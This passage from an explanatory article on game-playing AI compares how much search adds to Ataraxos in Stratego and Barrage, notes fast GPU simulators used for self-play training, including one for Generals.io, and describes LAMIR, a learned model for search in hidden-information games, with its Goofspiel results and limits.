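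In chess, by comparison, 400 simulations added 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy network in 2024. Search adds less to Ataraxos partly because it is designed to imitate a single step of training, so more computation can't improve it much further. Most of Ataraxos's strength was already in the network. In Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, the policy network alone won 50-game matches against three of the four top-ranked humans. It beat Niemeijer with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws. With search, Ataraxos won a second match against him with 31 wins, 14 losses and 5 draws, although he had by then learned something about its style. Fifty games are too few to measure the difference precisely, but it is consistent with the Elo figures.

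Even where search adds little, exact rules remain useful for training. The team wrote a Stratego simulator for graphics cards, designed for about 10 million moves a second, and training used 208 billion moves. The simulator had to enforce awkward rules that depend on earlier moves, such as the limit on chasing an enemy piece back and forth. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a similar pattern for Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information. The network learned by self-play on a simulator that runs at more than 40 million frames a second. After seven days of training on four graphics cards, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

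### Learning the model of a hidden-information game

MuZero's method can't be applied directly to games with hidden information, and Schrittwieser and colleagues excluded poker from its scope. MuZero's hidden state represents one position, but search in these games has to consider a set of possible positions. Kubíček and Lisý's program, LAMIR, learns a model designed for this kind of search.

LAMIR's dynamics function takes a hidden state for each player's view of the game and both players' moves. It returns the next two hidden states, the reward, and whether the game has ended. Another network predicts which moves are legal, whereas MuZero relies on its learned move probabilities below the root of its search tree. LAMIR also learns to group similar private situations to keep the search small. For example, it could represent the 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em by a small fixed number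 of typical ones. During play, it builds a tree from the learned model and solves it with CFR.

The researchers tested LAMIR on Goofspiel, where players bid cards for prizes. In their version, players don't see each other's bids. The opponent was a network trained with DeepNash's learning method, without search. LAMIR could group situations by the legal moves available or by the strategy its own network would play in them.

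| Cards per player | Wins, grouping by legal moves | Wins, grouping by strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.5% | 61.6% |
| 13 | 60.7% | 58.3% |
| 15 | 80.5% | 61.8% |

Search with a learned model helped in every test, though how much it helped varied considerably with the grouping. In a much smaller Goofspiel game, where LAMIR could represent every private situation separately, it learned an almost exact model. The remaining errors came mainly from its predicted rewards.

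LAMIR still needs a simulator during training that reveals what both players saw. It isn't designed for games with chance events, which rules out most card games for now. The theory behind its search also doesn't cover Stratego or Fog of War chess once LAMIR has grouped the private situations. Kubíček and Lisý did not play it against a search with the exact rules in the large games. Such a search would have to handle far too many situations there unless it also grouped them.
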